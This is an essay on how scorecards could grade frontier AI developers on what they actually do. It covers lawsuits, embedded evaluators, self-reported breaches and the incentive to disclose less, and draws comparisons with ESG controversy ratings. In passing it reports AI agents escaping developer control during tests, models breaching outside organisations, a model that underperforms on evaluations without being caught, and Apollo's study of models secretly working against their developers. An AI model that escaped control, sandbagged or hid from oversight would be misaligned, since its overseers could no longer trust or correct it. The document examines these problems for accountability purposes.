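This is close to an adherence case, but the cover page cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter, because the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general. The state wants court orders, repayment of any improper profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims.

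The case also shows how hard it is to get evidence from inside a company, even with a subpoena. The California Attorney General says OpenAI supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

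OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit appeared to single it out for something every major lab had found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). A grader should treat the suit's claims as allegations for now. The number of incidents is stronger evidence, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

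### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. These evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so they could watch how each company makes decisions as well as test the finished model.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may still do honest work, but it would be a poor choice for convincing sceptics.

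By mid-October, Anthropic had also given employee-level access to a six-person team from METR. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but said that six people couldn't audit a frontier lab. He argued that they would have to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents and would leave many things unreviewed.

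OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on the day that California sued it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within agreed access; a second assessment is under discussion |
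| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models; a longer follow-up is planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by studying the inside of the model | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI picked good partners but doesn't think the agreements fulfil Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. He also notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That seems right, although Apollo's findings could be relevant to one of those commitments. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for some models it uses internally, and Apollo will examine whether the company would detect a model that tried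 to get around them.

### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed a one-page voluntary agreement with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

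Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. So two companies could both report a successful audit after very different examinations. The auditor's job is to assess whether a company's controls and monitoring work, which overlaps with checking whether it follows its framework but isn't the same.

Under deadlines the White House set on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before a company has settled the standards to audit. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the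 accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some companies may therefore meet the deadline with evaluations they had already arranged.

### Could a scorecard use the results?

A scorecard could use these reviews, but a report that mentions no breach may mean only that the reviewers couldn't find one or couldn't publish it. A breach appears in a public report only if the reviewers see it, which depends on their access; decide to report it, which depends on payment; and can publish what they found, which depends on the publication terms.

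A clean report is weaker evidence of compliance if reviewers might miss a breach, fail to report it or be unable to publish it. In a hypothetical example, a grader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has seriously breached its framework. The reviewers have a 60% chance of seeing a breach, an 80% chance of reporting one they see, and a 70% chance of being able to publish what they report. Assuming they never report a breach that didn't happen, about 34% of breaches would become public, and after a clean report the grader should still put the chance of a breach at about 40%. If the reviewers' chances were 90% at each stage, about 73% of breaches would become public, and a clean report would lower the grader's estimate to about 21%.

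Access is weakest where the company chooses the evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can approve each member of the research team in many cases and choose which staff they interview. Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, other employees could reasonably conclude that speaking to an evaluator is risky. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous interviews and strong whistleblower protection to reduce such self-censorship.

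The usual worry is that a reviewer paid by the company will go easy on it to keep its business. But reviewers also have a reason to be strict, since one that misses an obvious breach may lose the trust that makes its work worth buying. Reviewers who use their own money, as some non-profits may do in Anthropic's pilots, avoid the direct conflict of interest, but they still need the company's permission to review it again.

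The terms for publishing evaluators' reports are still changing. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

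What Apollo can publish depends on the details of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise, and a grader could treat many refusals as a warning sign.

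Graders could ask each company for the list of controls, how many its reviewers tested, how many failed, and how many findings the company redacted. They could then give credit for adherence only where a reviewer had examined it, and count other outside tests as process. OpenAI's four agreements would earn it some credit for process but almost none for adherence. Anthropic would get credit for giving METR wider access, but it would get no adherence score until METR or another reviewer published findings on whether it had kept its commitments.

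## Does grading conduct punish companies that promise and disclose more?

If METR's team at Anthropic finds that the company broke part of its framework, the breach will count against Anthropic. A competitor with no framework and no reviewers can't receive such a finding. So a grader who gives more weight to conduct could reward companies for promising and publishing less.

Each specific promise a company makes is another one it can break, so a company can avoid breaking promises by making none. Disclosure also matters, even between companies that made the same promises, because a company that looks for its own failures and reports them will have more known failures than one that doesn't look.

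### Counting broken promises

Suppose there are 40 practices that the public could reasonably expect of any frontier developer, such as testing before release whether each model can help someone make biological weapons. Company A promises all 40 and carries out 36. Company B promises five and carries out those five plus seven others. Company C promises none of them and carries out ten.

| Measure | A | B | C | Ranking |
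|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises broken | 4 | 0 | 0 | B and C tie, then A |
| Share of promises kept | 90% | 100% | Undefined | B, then A, with C unranked |
| Number of promises kept | 36 | 5 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Share of the 40 practices carried out | 90% | 30% | 25% | A, B, C |

Each company's conduct is the same in every row, so the penalty comes from the choice of denominator. A does three times as much as B and ranks lower only when the grader ignores the practices that B never promised.

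That choice also affects what companies will promise next. If the grader counts breaches, any promise A might break can only hurt its score. If the grader uses the share kept, a new promise raises A's expected score only if A is more than 90% likely to keep it, so an ambitious promise with a 70% chance of success would lower the score. Counting the promises kept rewards making more of them, so A could gain by splitting one promise to publish a system card into ten promises about its chapters. A common list avoids both problems because the grader writes it and a promise by itself earns nothing.

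Existing scorecards mostly grade companies on a common list of indicators, as the Future of Life Institute's does. Wang and colleagues did the same for companies that signed the White House commitments, but a company that refused to sign received no score.

Scores on a common list still depend on what the grader can see. If company C doesn't disclose its ten practices, a grader who gives no credit without public evidence will score it at 0%. This gives C a reason to publish its good work but not its failures.

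### Breaches that companies report themselves

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four shortfalls:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- In some tests it left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step.
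- In one field it hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering any of them, so a grader who counts known breaches would record four for Anthropic and none for a company that never reviewed its own compliance.

The disclosure of 30 July 2026 was much more serious. Anthropic announced that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests. A later letter from the office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called Anthropic's account "troubling on its own terms". By that account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to the letter, there is no indication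 that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

That criticism is fair, but it relies on dates that Anthropic supplied. Much of what outsiders know about the repairs also comes from the company. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and that some were still waiting for manual review.

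Two weeks after the July announcement, Anthropic disclosed another failure in a risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not cover its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers, from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that vetted them did not screen them adequately.

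Anthropic used one of its models to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to find flaws, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

This disclosure weakens an earlier verdict in Anthropic's favour. The company appeared to keep its promise when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Whether the gap breached the policy depends on how the policy treated contractors, so a grader should probably now change "kept" to "unclear". If Anthropic had not disclosed the gap, the grade would have remained "kept".

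The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have checked and found nothing, found something and kept quiet, or not checked.

Grading companies from some public records can penalise disclosure itself. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards includes an entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), whose subject is Anthropic's own risk report. A grader who counted entries would mark Anthropic down for publishing that report.

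The same could happen with the company's own risk ratings, because a company that publishes no estimate never has to report an increase. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Outside review has a similar effect, because reviewers can't find weak arguments at a company that doesn't publish its arguments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's previous risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR pointed out that this conclusion rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, because the model was too good for most relevant tests to be informative.

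Well-informed readers can allow for all this. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic had revealed a lot that it "did not have to disclose", some of it alarming. His view of the company still became moderately more positive, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and wouldn't have expected to hear about all of them. That reasoning seems right, but few people who see only a headline or a letter grade will know enough to follow it.

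### Companies with no policy and no known cases

The Future of Life Institute's experts faced a version of this problem when assessing whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which have no published policy and no reported cases of retaliation. Some experts found "not much to evaluate", while others thought the lack of reported incidents was worth noting.

All three companies got an F for governance. Alibaba Cloud got a D- despite a documented case of retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault, and Meta got a D+ despite enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. Having no known cases didn't earn the three companies a better grade than competitors with bad records.

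But the governance grade also covers each company's legal structure and the text of its whistleblowing policy. A grader who looked only at known cases would have to put DeepSeek above Meta. A lack of reported cases proves little, so "unknown" is more accurate than a good or bad mark. A grader measuring accountability can still give a low mark for a missing policy, since a company can fix that at any time.

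The index as a whole doesn't punish companies for promising more, either. Anthropic got the highest grade for its framework even after dropping its pause pledge, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which had no framework, both got an F. This is limited reassurance, because the index probably gives text more weight than conduct. An index that gave conduct more weight might grade Anthropic lower.

### Do companies respond by promising less?

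There is some evidence that companies loosen promises they find hard to keep, but much less that scorecards are the reason.

Anthropic's 2024 review is the clearest case. After missing a three-month deadline by three days, the company added three months to the interval. It said, plausibly, that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It also concluded from the four shortfalls that it needed to track its compliance better, which should make future breaches easier to find, and that its policies needed more flexibility, which should make breaches rarer even if its behaviour doesn't change.

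The 2026 revisions continued in this direction. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version is built around flexibility and that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate parts for its recommendations to the whole industry and its commitments related to competitors. This makes it clearer which practices Anthropic is urging on everyone, but Anthropic cannot break a recommendation.

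In May 2026, Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. But The Next Web reports that, according to the August risk report, Anthropic's models may already significantly help relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. The models might therefore have met the old threshold.

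Mowshowitz accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen their rules, because if they never could, they would never write strict ones. He still thinks they should need much stronger reasons for a change than they do now, especially when a model is about to trigger the rule. He also thinks they should accept some real disadvantages to keep a rule, even when it has come to seem foolish.

None of these changes shows that Anthropic was trying to protect its grades, and its executives gave other reasons for dropping the pause pledge. Companies also sometimes promise more when a competitor does. According to AiNews, Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly comparable policies within months of Anthropic's first policy.

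A company can promise less while disclosing more. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same policy that introduced its regular risk reports, and one of those reports revealed the gap in its filters. A grader who combines promises and disclosure into one "openness" score would miss that they moved in opposite directions.

Some companies in other industries keep quiet about their environmental targets to avoid accusations of missing or exaggerating them, a practice called greenhushing. AI developers have a similar incentive to keep safety targets private, but whether they act on it is unknown. A promise that a lawyer deletes from a draft leaves no public trace, so proof would probably have to come from a former employee or a leaked draft.

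It is also plausible that people resent a broken promise more than no promise, because breaking one looks like hypocrisy. For AI companies, this is again conjecture. Some extra penalty seems fair, since the company benefited from the promise and other people relied on it. But the penalty is too large if it puts company A below company C, which carries out 26 fewer practices.

### Testing the remedies

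A grader can keep a modest penalty for broken promises without discouraging companies from making them. One way is to score each practice on the common list like this:

| | Carried out | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | 1 | −0.2 |
| Not promised | 0.8 | 0 |

Company A scores 88%, B 26.5% and C 20%. A company gains 0.2 points for promising a practice it carries out and loses 0.2 for promising one it doesn't, so it should promise anything it is more likely than not to do. If the grader increased the penalty for a broken promise to 1.8 points, a company would need to be at least 90% sure of keeping a promise before making it, and the grading would again discourage companies from making promises.

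Companies could respond by promising only what they already do. That would be fairly harmless, because a written promise makes it easier for outsiders to notice if the practice stops. Deciding who should write the list of grading criteria is harder. If the graders base it on the promises of the most forthcoming company, that company will start with an advantage.

A simpler option is to give a low mark to any company without a policy, as the Future of Life Institute already does. This encourages company C to write a policy, but C could avoid the low mark by making five easy promises, as B does. The low mark therefore works better alongside a common list, because a short policy would score poorly on it.

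Neither remedy deals with concealed breaches. For that, a grader could reduce the penalty for breaches that a company reports itself and increase it for those it hides. Let *s* be the penalty for a self-reported breach, *c* the penalty for a concealed one that comes to light, and *q* the chance that it does. A company that cares only about its expected grade will report the breach if:

*s* < *q* × *c*

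Suppose a self-reported breach lowers a company's grade by 0.3 points, the difference between a B and a B-. If outsiders discover only 10% of concealed breaches, the penalty for a discovered one must exceed 3 points, the difference between an A and a D, to make reporting the better choice. No company in the Future of Life Institute's index has that many points to lose, since Anthropic leads with 2.66, so heavier penalties alone can't solve the problem when detection is this poor.

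Better detection helps more. In the previous section's first example of outside review, about 34% of breaches became public. At that rate, the penalty for concealment would need to be only about 0.9 points. The grader could also halve the penalty for self-reported breaches, which would halve the penalty needed for concealment.

The discount shouldn't be so generous that reporting a breach improves a company's grade. Otherwise, a company could earn credit for reporting tests that finished three days late without reporting anything worse. The discount should also depend on how the breach came to light. Anthropic found its 2024 shortfalls in a review of its own compliance, but it began the July 2026 review after a competitor's disclosure. The Next Web described a third case, in which an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that contractors had obtained unauthorised access to its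 models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes, so it deserves credit for the repair but little for detection.

"Prompt" reporting is also hard to define. Anthropic disclosed the test incidents a week after it started its review, but about three months after the first one happened. If a grader measures only from the date of discovery, companies will look prompt even if they rarely check for problems. Publishing both intervals would avoid this.

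Disclosure can be partial, too. Before publishing the August risk report, Anthropic asked a Claude model with access to internal records to check the draft for omissions. The review, which Anthropic published, criticised the company for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents about how well its models were aligned. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. It deserves some credit for telling readers that the incident existed, but less than if it had described what happened.

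Some companies might be more candid in private. Homewood and colleagues note that the nuclear industry keeps its peer review results confidential, though a plant can announce that it was reviewed. They suggest that confidentiality can make managers and employees more open with reviewers. Confidentiality may well improve safety at the plant, but it leaves a public grader with almost nothing to score.

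### How far legal duties help

Laws such as California's, which require large developers to publish and follow a framework, make it harder to be company C. They are less effective against company B, because requiring a framework doesn't by itself determine how many specific promises it contains.

A duty to follow the framework may even encourage vagueness. In California, A's four breaches could cost it up to $4 million in fines, while B would pay nothing. That is little for a company the size of OpenAI, but lawsuits could cost more. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review showing a company knew about a potential harm and didn't respond appropriately could help establish negligence. They also want companies to replace optional wording with specific conditions. This is good advice for making compliance measurable, but it would expose the companies that follow it to more findings of non-compliance.

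Anthropic's separate, thinner framework for California fits this pattern, though one example doesn't show that the law caused companies to promise less.

A duty to report failures addresses silence more directly. Developers that sign the safety chapter of Europe's code of practice have this duty, so they can't properly conceal a failure just because the odds favour it. But their reports go to the regulator, so graders will still depend heavily on what companies volunteer. If regulators also specified the practices every framework must contain and published which companies carried them out, graders could score A, B and C against the same list.

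## What does ESG controversy screening show about grading conduct?

Investors have faced a similar problem for decades. Raters base much of a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) rating on the policies and figures it publishes. A company with excellent policies can still pollute a river, so most raters also do controversy screening. They track harmful events at a company and lower or cap its rating because of them.

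ESG raters have had to settle questions that graders of AI developers have barely begun to discuss, such as how to rank a chemical leak against a bribery case and when to stop counting each incident. Researchers have also compared older ratings with the companies' later conduct.

### How raters find and judge events

MSCI (2026), a large index and research company, collects allegations from public sources that it or a contractor has vetted, but it doesn't check whether the allegations are true. Its analysts first judge the severity of the alleged harm on two scales, one for its nature, where a death counts as "very serious", and one for its extent, where more than 1,000 people affected is "extremely widespread". They raise the severity by one level if the company allegedly covered up the event, punished workers who spoke out or harmed especially vulnerable people.

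The analysts then decide whether the company was directly or indirectly involved and whether it has resolved the matter. Together these judgements give a score from 0 to 10, with 10 for a company that has no controversies:

| Severity | Direct, ongoing | Indirect, ongoing | Direct, concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Severe | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Moderate | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Minor | 6 | 7 | 8 |

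MSCI gives a score of 0 a red flag, 1 an orange flag, 2 to 4 a yellow flag and anything higher a green flag. A company's overall score is the score of its worst case, so a company with ten red flags scores the same as a company with one. MSCI used to mark companies down for patterns of similar cases, but removed that rule in October 2025.

MSCI almost entirely disregards written policy when it flags controversies. It doesn't flag a company just for lacking a human rights policy, and a company accused of paying women less can't close the case by pointing to its diversity policy. The flags feed into a broader rating that does consider policies. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) treats controversy cases as part of its assessment of how well a company manages its risks.

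RepRisk, a Swiss data company, goes further and excludes everything that companies say about themselves, because it considers self-reported information unreliable, especially about risks. Its software and analysts screen more than 150,000 public sources in 30 languages every day. They grade each incident on three things:

- **Severity.** This depends on the consequences, the number of people affected, and whether the cause was an accident, negligence or intent.
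- **Reach.** An incident counts for more if an influential source reports it.
- **Novelty.** An incident also counts for more if the company hasn't faced that kind of problem in that place before.

RepRisk's index runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst. RepRisk combines a company's highest index value of the past two years with the average risk in its countries and industries to produce a letter rating from AAA to D.

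Including reach makes sense for measuring reputational risk, which is RepRisk's business. It makes less sense for measuring care, since coverage in a global newspaper doesn't make an accident more careless. Novelty is also an odd criterion for grading conduct, because it gives a first offence more weight than a repeat. RepRisk's *Transparency Commitment Charter* says that a company cannot influence its own score. Flattering press releases indeed have no effect, but if a company announces its own failure, newspapers may well report it, and RepRisk will then count it.

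Morningstar Sustainalytics' *Information Center for Issuers* describes a scale for rating controversies from Category 1 to Category 5, the worst. The process begins with daily news screening. According to Sustainalytics' *Controversies Research* (2021), an analyst proposes a rating and a more senior colleague reviews it. If the rating would change by a large amount, the firm also contacts the company and asks a committee of senior staff for approval.

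In September 2025, Morningstar Sustainalytics began giving each event two scores, according to its *ESG Controversies Research Methodology Update* (2025). One score covers the event's impact on the world, based on its severity, its spread, the company's role and what the company did to repair the harm. The other covers the financial risk to the company, and only this score now counts towards the main ESG rating. The firm also stopped counting Category 1 and 2 events in that rating, although investors can still see them in the report.

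This separation is useful, but it means an event can do great harm and barely affect the main rating if the company is unlikely to lose money over it. Investors may be content with that, but a scorecard written for the public would need to use the impact score.

Some raters do more to establish the facts. ISS STOXX's *Norm-Based Research* describes talking with companies and other interested parties to check the facts and dismiss unfounded allegations. S&P Global's *MSA Methodology Guidebook* describes a method for rating the impact of an event and the company's response, then applying a multiplier to the company's score on the relevant criteria.

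### How quickly raters forgive

Suppose a company causes a serious accident and, after the first reports, nobody writes about it again. Under the raters' published rules, its effect would fade like this:

| Method | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCI, very severe and direct | 0 out of 10 (red flag) | 0 out of 10 (red flag) | Off the record |
| RepRisk index, starting at 60 | About 13 | 0 | 0 |
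| LSEG's older score | Full effect | None | None |
| LSEG's newer score | Half weight | None | None |

LSEG is the London Stock Exchange Group, whose two methods are explained below. The row for the older method assumes that the company's financial year ends in December.

RepRisk holds its index steady for two weeks, then lowers it by 25 points every two months until it reaches 25. The index then takes 18 months to fall to zero. The letter rating doesn't fade in the same way, because it uses the index's two-year peak.

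MSCI takes the longest to drop a case. It normally concludes a very severe case only after three years without public criticism, and removes it a year later. The three years are counted from the latest criticism, not from the event, so a lawsuit or a persistent campaign group can keep a case open much longer. Keeping it open seems right if the company still hasn't repaired the harm. But if two companies caused the same harm and one of them has more critics, its case will stay open longer.

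### LSEG's combined score

LSEG (2026) has the simplest rule for combining what a company reports with what it has done. It calculates an ESG score from company disclosures and a controversies score from media reports on 23 topics, which include privacy, customer safety and responsible research. Both run from 0 to 100, and a company with no controversies gets 100 on the second. If *E* is the ESG score and *C* the controversies score:

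combined score = *E*, if *C* ≥ *E*

combined score = (*E* + *C*) / 2, if *C* < *E*

In one of LSEG's examples, a small water company has an ESG score of 63.9 and a controversies score of 25. Its combined score is the average of the two, about 44.5, which lowers its grade from a B to a C+.

The 25 comes from a ranking. LSEG counts each company's controversies, adjusts the count for size, and ranks the companies in the same industry that had any. In the example, only two of the 22 water companies had any, with one controversy each. The small company ranked below the medium-sized one, and they got 25 and 75 respectively. If the small company had been the only one with a controversy, the same formula would have given it 50 and a combined score of 57. It would have lost about 7 points instead of 19 for the same event.

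LSEG ignored the medium-sized company's controversies score of 75 because it was higher than the company's ESG score of 41.5, so the company lost nothing. The rule therefore penalises companies with good reports more readily than companies with poor ones. It also caps the penalty at half of the ESG score, because LSEG averages the two scores.

The size adjustment is meant to correct for the extra media coverage that large companies attract:

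| Market value | Weight of each controversy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion or more | 0.33 |
| 2 billion to 10 billion | 0.67 |
| Under 2 billion | 1 |

A large company with three controversies thus has an adjusted count of 0.99, just below a small company with one. LSEG calls the multipliers "severity weights", but they depend only on company size. The score doesn't account for how bad each controversy was, so a fatal explosion and a dispute over executive pay can have the same effect.

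LSEG has since built a second model. The trade publication A-Team Insight reports that LSEG started over because the older models no longer met clients' needs. In the new model, LSEG (2026) keeps news out of the core ESG score and offers separate "Plus" scores, two of which subtract points for controversies.

LSEG's new controversy score covers ten kinds of event and gives rarer kinds more weight. One new report of child labour scores about 4.5 out of 5 in its category, while one of anti-competitive behaviour scores about 1.2. LSEG averages the ten categories and adjusts for company size with a formula based on average market value over two years, which avoids the sudden jumps between three size classes. The result can lower a company's core score by up to about 2.4 points on a five-point scale, though LSEG deducts less if the core score is already low.

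This improves on the older rule because the penalty grows with the controversy score instead of depending on whether one number is above another. Users can also see the core score and the deduction separately. The new method still relies mainly on counting reports within each category, so it doesn't solve the problem of severity.

### Volkswagen's top rating

In September 2015, the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices named Volkswagen the leader of the car industry. Volkswagen said it had scored 91 out of 100 in the underlying assessment, with top marks in areas including compliance and climate strategy. About a week later, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating on emissions tests.

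Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected when a car was being tested and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. The indices removed Volkswagen in October.

For most of those years, the raters could not have given Volkswagen's bad conduct more weight, because the company was hiding it. The first strong evidence came in 2014 from engineers at West Virginia University, who drove three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. Two were Volkswagens, and on some routes they emitted as much as 35 times the legal limit. But the published study didn't name the manufacturer, so a rater that relied on news reports would have had little evidence against Volkswagen until the regulators acted.

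A controversy score could change once the scandal broke, but not always by much. Under LSEG's older rule, controversies can't lower an ESG score of 91 below 45.5, which is still a C+.

The cheating should worry people who grade AI developers because the cars behaved well only when they detected a test. OpenAI's Astra can underperform without being detected, which is different from a company rigging a test, but in both cases a good result may be weak evidence of behaviour outside the laboratory.

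### Do the ratings predict what companies do?

Researchers have tested ESG ratings most thoroughly on pollution, because US factories must report their toxic releases and regulators keep records of violations. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009) used such records to check KLD's ratings of nearly 600 large US companies. KLD, then the most widely used rater, listed environmental "strengths", such as pollution prevention programmes, separately from "concerns", such as large emissions or regulatory problems.

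The concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well. Companies with more of them had slightly more pollution and violations in later years, and the difference was statistically significant. The strengths didn't accurately predict either outcome. The researchers also found that KLD could have made better predictions from public data it wasn't using.

This is probably the best evidence for grading conduct, since the strengths depended more on programmes and intentions, and the concerns more on what had happened. But the effect was slight even for factories, which tend to pollute in much the same way from one year to the next. An AI company's next model may differ from its last far more than a factory's pollution changes in a year.

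In *Measuring Corporate Environmental Performance*, Delmas and Blass (2010) compared 15 chemical companies and found that those with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to have higher toxic releases and worse compliance. With so few companies, this could be partly chance. It also doesn't show that good management causes pollution, since the companies with the most to clean up have the most reason to set up management systems and publish reports. A grader who gave most of the credit for documents would still have ranked many of these companies in the wrong order.

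Later work on larger samples points in a similar direction. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG Funds Make Stakeholder-Friendly Investments?*, studied US funds between 2010 and 2018. Companies in self-described ESG funds had worse records of complying with labour and environmental laws than companies in the same managers' other funds. ESG scores were higher for companies that disclosed more, but not for companies with better compliance records or lower carbon emissions.

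There is also some evidence that past events predict future ones. Glossner (2021) used RepRisk's data in *Repeat Offenders* and found that companies with many past incidents went on to have more. A portfolio of such US companies returned about 3.5% a year less than standard models predict. Serafeim and Yoon (2022) found in *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News* that the average of several raters' scores predicted later ESG news, but less well when the raters disagreed.

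These studies come closest to testing whether controversy scores predict harm, but they measure harm through news reports. A company that journalists already watch closely will have more reported incidents in both periods, even if it behaves no worse than other companies. Investment returns are also a poor measure of harm. In its podcast *Sustainability Now*, MSCI reports that investors could exclude companies with the worst controversies without hurting performance. That is useful to investors, but a regulator can't learn from it whether those companies went on to do more damage.

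### Why raters disagree

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six major raters in *Aggregate Confusion*. The correlations between their overall ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. To find out why, the researchers sorted 709 indicators into common categories and split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Measurement: the raters assess the same thing with different indicators | 56% |
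| Scope: the raters assess different things | 38% |
| Weights: the raters value the same things differently | 6% |

Two raters might both assess how a company treats its workers, but one might look at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits over labour practices. The AI scorecards have the same problem with whistleblowing, where a company can get very different grades for its policy and for its treatment of whistleblowers.

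The small share for weights suggests that two graders could both count conduct for half of the grade and still produce quite different rankings, if one counts lawsuits and the other counts late system cards. Weights could still matter, because these raters may have chosen fairly similar ones, and a deliberate shift from text to conduct would be a much larger change.

The researchers also found a "rater effect". A company that did well in one of a rater's categories was likely to do well in that rater's other categories, which suggests that a general impression of the company influenced the individual scores. The Future of Life Institute limits this by keeping experts to their own fields, but can't prevent it, because a panel member may have firm opinions about a company before grading it.

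### What AI graders could borrow

AI graders could keep events separate from the main score, almost exactly as ESG controversy screening does. A scorecard could show a company's grade for its policies and tests, then list each serious event beside it with its severity, the company's role and the current status. Readers who disagreed with the deduction for these events could then ignore it or make their own. The Future of Life Institute's case histories would be a good starting point.

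MSCI's severity scale would also help, since two graders who use the same written levels are less likely to treat the same event very differently. Its extra penalty for punishing workers who speak out fits AI companies well. But the scale's treatment of future harm needs to change. MSCI generally rates the nature of a harm as "minimal" if the harm is only expected in the future, and such a case normally starts no higher than Moderate, however many people might be affected. This is sensible for an oil pipeline that hasn't been built yet, but a developer that releases a model without adequate protection against biological weapons would get a yellow flag at worst, unless some aggravating circumstance applied. Corvane, the invented company that cut outside testing from a month to five days, might well keep a green flag.

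A fixed rule for how long an event counts against a company would be better than leaving each expert to decide. Starting that period only once the company has fixed the problem would be closer to MSCI's practice than to LSEG's. Graders of AI developers should probably also keep events visible after they stop counting, so that readers can recognise a repeat.

The size correction is harder to copy. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would all fall into LSEG's top class and get the same weight, though the number of people using their models differs greatly. The discount is also reasonable for minor complaints but not for catastrophes. If a very large developer's model caused a thousand deaths, it would make no sense to count the event a third as much because the company attracts a lot of press coverage.

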